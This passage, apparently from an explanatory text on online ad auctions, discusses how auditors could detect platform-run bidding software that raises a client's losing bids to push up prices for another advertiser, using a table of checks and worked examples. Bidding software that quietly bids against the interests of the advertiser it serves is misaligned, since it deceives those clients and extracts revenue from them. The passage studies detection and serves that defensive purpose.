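| Compare total payments with total GMV | Two published totals and η | Payments outside the promised range | Advertisers who pay far more than others |
| Recalculate prices | Bids and click rates in each auction | A false runner-up bid on the bill | A real losing bid that the software raised |
| Compare losing bids with the slot's value to the loser | Auction records and advertisers' goals | A bid of 9 for a slot worth 6 | High prices from bids at or below value |
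| Retrain with a lower η | The bidding program and its training data | How much the floor adds to each advertiser's payments | How advertisers would respond |
| Return some ads to hand-set bids at random | A live experiment | Advertisers who would do better without the software | Effects of many advertisers leaving at once |

The first check is the easiest, because anyone can work out the take rate and the combined return if a platform publishes η, total payments and total GMV. Publishing separate totals for each product category would make it harder to hide a high take rate in one category behind a low rate in another.

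Recalculating prices would catch the cheating that Akbarpour and Li describe, in which the auctioneer invents a second-highest bid, but not the bid of 9 in B's name, because the price would match the recorded bids.

To find that problem, an auditor has to compare B's bid with what the slot was worth to B. A bid above that value doesn't prove abuse, because software that maximises value under a limit on average returns may overbid in some auctions and make up for it in others. The auditor could compare auctions in which B's expected value, budget and other limits are the same, and check whether B bids more when another of the platform's clients is likely to win. If B bids 6 against weak rivals and 9 whenever A is bidding 10, the higher bid probably serves the platform.

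Bids normally depend to some extent on rivals. MACG's networks, for example, use averages over all the ads in an auction. The auditor would therefore need access to the program as well as the bids, to test whether B's bid still rises once the revenue target is removed.

Publishing all the bids would be a mistake. It would help bidding rings catch cheats and show competitors what an advertiser's customers are worth. It also might not raise revenue. When Zhao and Berman gave the sellers' programs access to each other's bids, the platform's revenue hardly changed, and the outcome moved slightly closer to full collusion. Having an independent auditor examine the records in confidence avoids exposing them to rings and competitors.

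The platform could also show each advertiser every bid the software made in that advertiser's name, including losing bids. B would then see a bid of 9 for a slot it valued at 6. B has little reason to object to that one bid, because it paid nothing. But the software may have used A's losing bids to do the same to B in other auctions, and A and B could find out by comparing their records.
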